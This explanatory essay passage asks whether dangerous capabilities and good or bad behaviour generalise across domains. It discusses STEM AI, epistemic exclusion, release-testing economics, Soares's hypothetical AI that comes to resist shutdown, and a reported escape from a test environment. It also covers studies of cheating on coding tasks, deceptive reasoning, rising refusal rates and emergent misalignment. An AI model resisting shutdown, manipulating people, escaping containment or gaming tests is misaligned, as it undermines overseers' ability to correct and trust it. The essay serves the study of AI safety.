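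They also worry about mistakes in building the system, because they think only a small change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them. A programming error that reversed a system's goal would probably have worse results if the goal concerned human preferences than if it was to solve puzzles.

These plans could also make a system easier to monitor. Someone examining a network might learn to tell whether it is processing information about physics or about people. It would be much harder to tell whether it is modeling a person to help or to manipulate them, because both use the same knowledge.

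Yudkowsky proposed a related restriction on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. His "behaviorist genie" would carry out orders without modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It might, for example, predict how often an operator presses a button without representing what the operator believes. The genie could still understand material objects and technology extremely well. Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would prevent it from manipulating its programmers or committing "mindcrime", which means simulating a mind in enough detail that the simulation could suffer.

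The behaviorist genie is an example of epistemic exclusion. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines this as a limitation that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or lets it use only restricted models there. Ideally, the limitation should be reflectively stable, meaning that the AI wouldn't remove it even if it could. This is stricter than STEM AI, which mostly relies on the model never seeing the relevant material, because an epistemic exclusion would have to hold even when the AI had evidence that would improve its predictions.

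Each plan fails under a different kind of carry-over. The table includes Drexler's collection of specialised services, which also depends on separability.

| Plan | What the developer leaves out | Carry-over that would break the plan |
|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Problems that involve people | Scientific skill makes the model good at predicting people |
| AI without human models | Human preferences and behaviour | The tasks themselves reveal enough about the people who set them |
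| Behaviorist genie | Detailed models of minds | Knowledge of other subjects lets the AI work out what minds will do |
| Specialised services | Breadth | A bounded task teaches skills that are useful almost everywhere |

### How the plans fare on each view

If competence is general, STEM AI has a serious problem, because original science is the kind of work that Barnett and Gillen think requires a general ability to search for plans. The model would start out ignorant of people, but it could learn about them from its operators' requests or anything else it observed. It would also have a reason to learn about them if more resources would help it achieve its goals. Leaving people out of its training would then delay manipulation but not prevent it. The plan might still be useful for a system only somewhat better than human scientists, if people used the system for a limited time and monitored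 it closely.

If competence is local, the plan should work as long as the developer keeps human material out. The main objection is then that the system would be less useful.

On the shared-skills view, skill at planning and at revising failed hypotheses would carry over from science to persuasion, but knowledge of what a particular audience believes would not. STEM AI should therefore be a poor persuader at first. It might be a very good hacker, though, because its training includes engineering, and most of the skills needed for a network intrusion are ordinary engineering skills. Keeping knowledge of people out of training therefore doesn't keep out every dangerous skill. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 exploited a software vulnerability, which a model that knew nothing about people could in principle also do.

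Leaving material out of the training data may weaken a capability without eliminating it, as happened with the protein models trained without viral proteins. But a STEM AI might infer less about people than those models did about viruses, because viruses share much of their chemistry with other living things, while physics and psychology have less in common.

Filtering out information about people would also remove far more of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8 or 9 percent of their documents to exclude hazardous biology. Nearly everything on the web is by people, for people or about them, and even a physics paper tries to convince its readers. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even highly abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models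 of humans than one trained on human text and video. A developer who did this would have to give up the broad pretraining that current language models depend on.

Human oversight also makes it harder to keep knowledge of people out of a model. People can judge only the model's results, such as whether a proof is valid, or they can also judge its reasoning. Judging its reasoning may catch dangerous methods earlier, but it teaches the model more about its judges. To limit that knowledge, a developer may have to give up some of the oversight that would make the model safer.

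Hubinger himself worried that a model that reasons only about its sandbox might still create other models that reason about the outside world. He also noted that STEM AI couldn't help align later systems with human wishes, because that work requires reasoning about people. It might even make the world more dangerous if the technology it produced made advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Kumar and Garrabrant raise a similar problem about usefulness, since it isn't obvious how to get from a superhuman theorem prover to a good future.

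Yudkowsky recognised a more basic problem with epistemic exclusion, which is that most facts are linked to many others. The price of a metal depends on what its buyers want, and the safety of a bridge depends on how people drive. An AI that predicts either well has learned something about people. Yudkowsky also said that nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that an exclusion would probably be only metastable, lasting until the AI found that it had to model the forbidden subject to do its job. The essay supports this with a single scenario and acknowledges obvious objections, but the worry is reasonable for any capable system whose task depends on the excluded subject.

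### The cost of each mistake

A developer who wrongly assumes that two capabilities are separable may release a model with a dangerous capability that nobody has tested for. The opposite mistake means giving up a useful system that would have been safe. It is usually easier to correct, because a developer can release a model it has held back but can't recall one whose parameters are public.

Suppose a company has trained a science model, and *p* is the probability that this training has also made it dangerously good at hacking. The company can release the model untested, hold it back, or test it and hold it back only if the test finds the capability. The following costs are hypothetical:

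- Releasing a dangerous model costs $1,000 million.
- Holding back any model costs $50 million in lost benefits.
- The test costs $2 million, misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones.

The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then

release untested: 1,000*p*

hold back: 50

test first: 2 + *p*(0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 50) + (1 − *p*)(0.05 × 50) = 4.5 + 237.5*p*

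Testing has a lower expected loss than releasing the model untested once *p* exceeds 4.5 / 762.5, or about 0.6 percent. It has a lower expected loss than holding the model back until *p* reaches 45.5 / 237.5, or about 19 percent. Above 19 percent, a clean result isn't reassuring enough to justify running the test, because the test misses one dangerous model in five.

The quality of the test affects this range a great deal.

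| Cost of test | Dangerous models missed | Testing is the cheapest option when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 5% | 0.5% to 48% |
| $2 million | 20% | 0.6% to 19% |
| $10 million | 50% | 2.6% to 7.2% |

Persuasion tests are probably closer to the last row than hacking tests are, because they require many human listeners and are weak evidence of whether a campaign would succeed. If so, the company could base fewer release decisions on tests and would have to rely more on its forecast.

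If the harm from releasing a dangerous model cost ten times as much, the test in the middle row would be the cheapest option only at probabilities between about 0.06 and 2.2 percent. Holding the model back would be cheaper at any higher probability. In practice, a company could also add safeguards or limit access, which would cost less than holding the model back completely.

The three views matter here mainly because they lead to different values of *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.1 percent if competence is local and 60 percent if it is general. Someone who gives the local view a 99 percent chance of being right and the general view 1 percent should put *p* at about 0.7 percent, which is enough to justify the test in the middle row. A developer would need more confidence in the local view than the evidence supports to justify skipping that test.

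Companies may still be tempted to skip it, because they bear most of the cost of holding a model back, while other people bear most of the harm from a dangerous release.

### Absence of training as evidence of safety

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Inability means the system couldn't cause the harm in question even if it tried. Control means safeguards would stop it, and trustworthiness means it wouldn't try even though it could. Deference means relying on the judgement of other, credible AI systems.

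A developer could argue that a model is safe because it can't hack, and cite as evidence that it wasn't trained to. That evidence is weak if skills carry over from other domains. Anthropic said it didn't train Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 to hack, yet Opus 5 was far better at writing exploits.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on both hacking and influence campaigns instead of treating the lack of training as a reason to skip testing. This fits the CSIS approach of choosing which capabilities to test by their place on a credible path to harm, whether or not a developer has trained for them. With this approach, nobody has to settle how far competence carries over before choosing what to test.

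Evaluators who know that a model wasn't trained to hack may expect it to be weak at hacking. They may then give it fewer attempts, poorer tools or less time, and take its low score as confirmation. A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability should therefore report how hard evaluators looked for that capability, as well as what it left out of the training.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

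If developers can't prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, they might rely on good behaviour spreading too. Soares expects it won't spread far enough. In his view, many kinds of training teach the same lessons, but those lessons don't determine what the AI is trying to achieve. A system can correct its false beliefs by testing them against the world, but no similar process brings its goals closer to what people want.

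Soares imagines a company that trains its AI to accept being shut down and sees it behave well in every game and simulation. Once the AI's capabilities generalise far beyond those settings, it understands that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals. The lessons that made it capable still apply, but it no longer accepts being shut down. He again compares this to evolution, which gave humans a desire for sex that served reproduction until they invented contraception.

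Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, has argued that alignment may generalise further than capabilities do. One reason is that judging whether an outcome is good is often easier than bringing it about. A language model that has read millions of discussions of right and wrong may recognise a cruel plan in a field where it couldn't carry one out. But recognising cruelty doesn't guarantee the model will avoid it, and Soares says that a model's ability to answer moral questions tells us little about how hard alignment is.

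*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* accepts that capabilities generalise further, but argues that how much further matters less than whether developers can align a system sufficiently well before it becomes very powerful. A commenter on the essay adds that a capable system will try to preserve its existing goals, so growing capability could make those goals more secure, whether they are good or bad.

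### Training good behaviour in one domain

OpenAI has tested how far good behaviour spreads in current models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on conversations that required traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model generated the conversations, each with its own criteria for a good response. The conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation.

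In one version of the experiment, every added conversation was about health. The researchers then tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It did better than the baseline on 17, with an average improvement of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on one evaluation.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
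|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Alignment questions | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% (not significant) |

The first result is the most striking, because medical conversations share very little subject matter with cheating on a programming test, but the two may share a trait. A model that learns to admit it can't verify a medical study might also become more willing to admit it can't solve a coding problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of their tests may depend on a few common tendencies, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. Their hypothesis is similar to the shared-skills view, with traits in place of skills.

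To check whether the reward mattered or only the conversations, the researchers also trained another model on conversations from all the domains but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding beneficial traits improved results on seven. The reward therefore seems to have caused most of the effect.

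A model can look better behaved by refusing more often. The model trained in all domains refused 23.9 percent of the time on alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. In ordinary conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations.

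The improvement also partly persisted when the researchers tried to undo it. They trained models to give bad medical advice, and scores on the general misalignment test fell by 0.36 for a model from before the reinforcement learning, but only by 0.08 for the model trained on beneficial traits. This comparison can't show that the traits were responsible, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model equally resistant.

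Different kinds of good behaviour seem to go together less than different abilities do. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between alignment evaluations was about 0.11, and the main common factor explained 28 percent of the variation. In Ren and colleagues' tests of general ability, the main common factor explained about 71 percent. The models and tests were too different for an exact comparison, but a developer should be more cautious about inferring one kind of good behaviour from another than about inferring one ability from another.

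These results favour Millidge over Soares only for models about as capable as today's. Soares predicted that alignment scores would improve before capabilities rose sharply, and that the improvement would falsely reassure developers. The study is therefore consistent with his view, though it shows that good behaviour can extend well beyond the subject in which a developer trains it.

### When bad behaviour spreads

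Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a well-behaved model on a narrow set of harmful examples could make it behave badly in unrelated situations. They called this emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, the examples were all insecure code, yet the trained model sometimes endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny, none of which was in the training examples. Other researchers have since found the effect in several model families, and after training on bad medical, financial or risk-taking advice.

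Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where the bad behaviour spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising) to make 12 sets of examples, each with 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful responses from one set, then tested them on all 12 and on a wider range of topics. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense.

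Bad behaviour spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained to tutor people badly in medicine would tend to tutor badly in finance too. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do. Anyone who used similarity of subject to decide where to test for the problem would have tested in the wrong place.

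Some of the pattern may come from how much opportunity each prompt gives the model to behave badly. A question about a risky investment allows a plausible but harmful answer, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves little room for one. Askin and colleagues found that prompts with more opportunity produced more misaligned responses, even within a single subject and task. A low rate on one kind of task therefore doesn't prove that the model's tendencies are safe.

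A model can also pick up misalignment from another model. Askin and colleagues misaligned a teacher model, then had student models learn from it using harmless prompts. Misalignment spread even when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. The training data affected how much misalignment a student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks were most misaligned. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that teachers passed on programming skill through mathematics questions.

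Training a misaligned model on good responses from almost any one of the 12 sets reduced its rate of misaligned responses nearly to zero. This is encouraging, but the models were fairly small and the researchers had deliberately trained them to be misaligned. The result doesn't show that developers could repair a frontier model that had learned to hide its misalignment.

### Why spreading behaviour isn't spreading ability

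Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior almost everywhere. The results mostly concern propensity, though, so they are weak evidence for the general view of competence. A model trained on web text can already write an extremist speech, and training on insecure code makes it more likely to do so. Exploiting a browser, by contrast, requires techniques that the model may not have.

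The two combine in a simple way:

chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 percent of the attacks it attempts. If training on bad advice raises the chance that it attempts one from 1 to 50 percent, the chance of harm rises fiftyfold, from 0.02 to 1 percent, even though the model is no better at hacking.

In another experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task had two coherent answers. They labelled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither was harmful. They first trained the model to prefer the aligned answers, then trained it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one subject, and it began giving misaligned answers elsewhere. The effect spread more widely from tasks the model had already learned well. This suggests that the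 spread depended on existing competence, and that the further training changed which answer the model gave.

Training a model to behave better can nevertheless improve its performance on ordinary work. In OpenAI's study, training on beneficial traits in all domains raised the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, from 23.4 to 30.5 percent. A model that stops looking for shortcuts may be more likely to fix the actual fault. Good working habits are partly a matter of propensity, and they can also help a model hack into systems. To find out whether hacking ability had spread, researchers would therefore have to test copies of the model that were equally willing to attempt the attacks and had the same tools and time limits.
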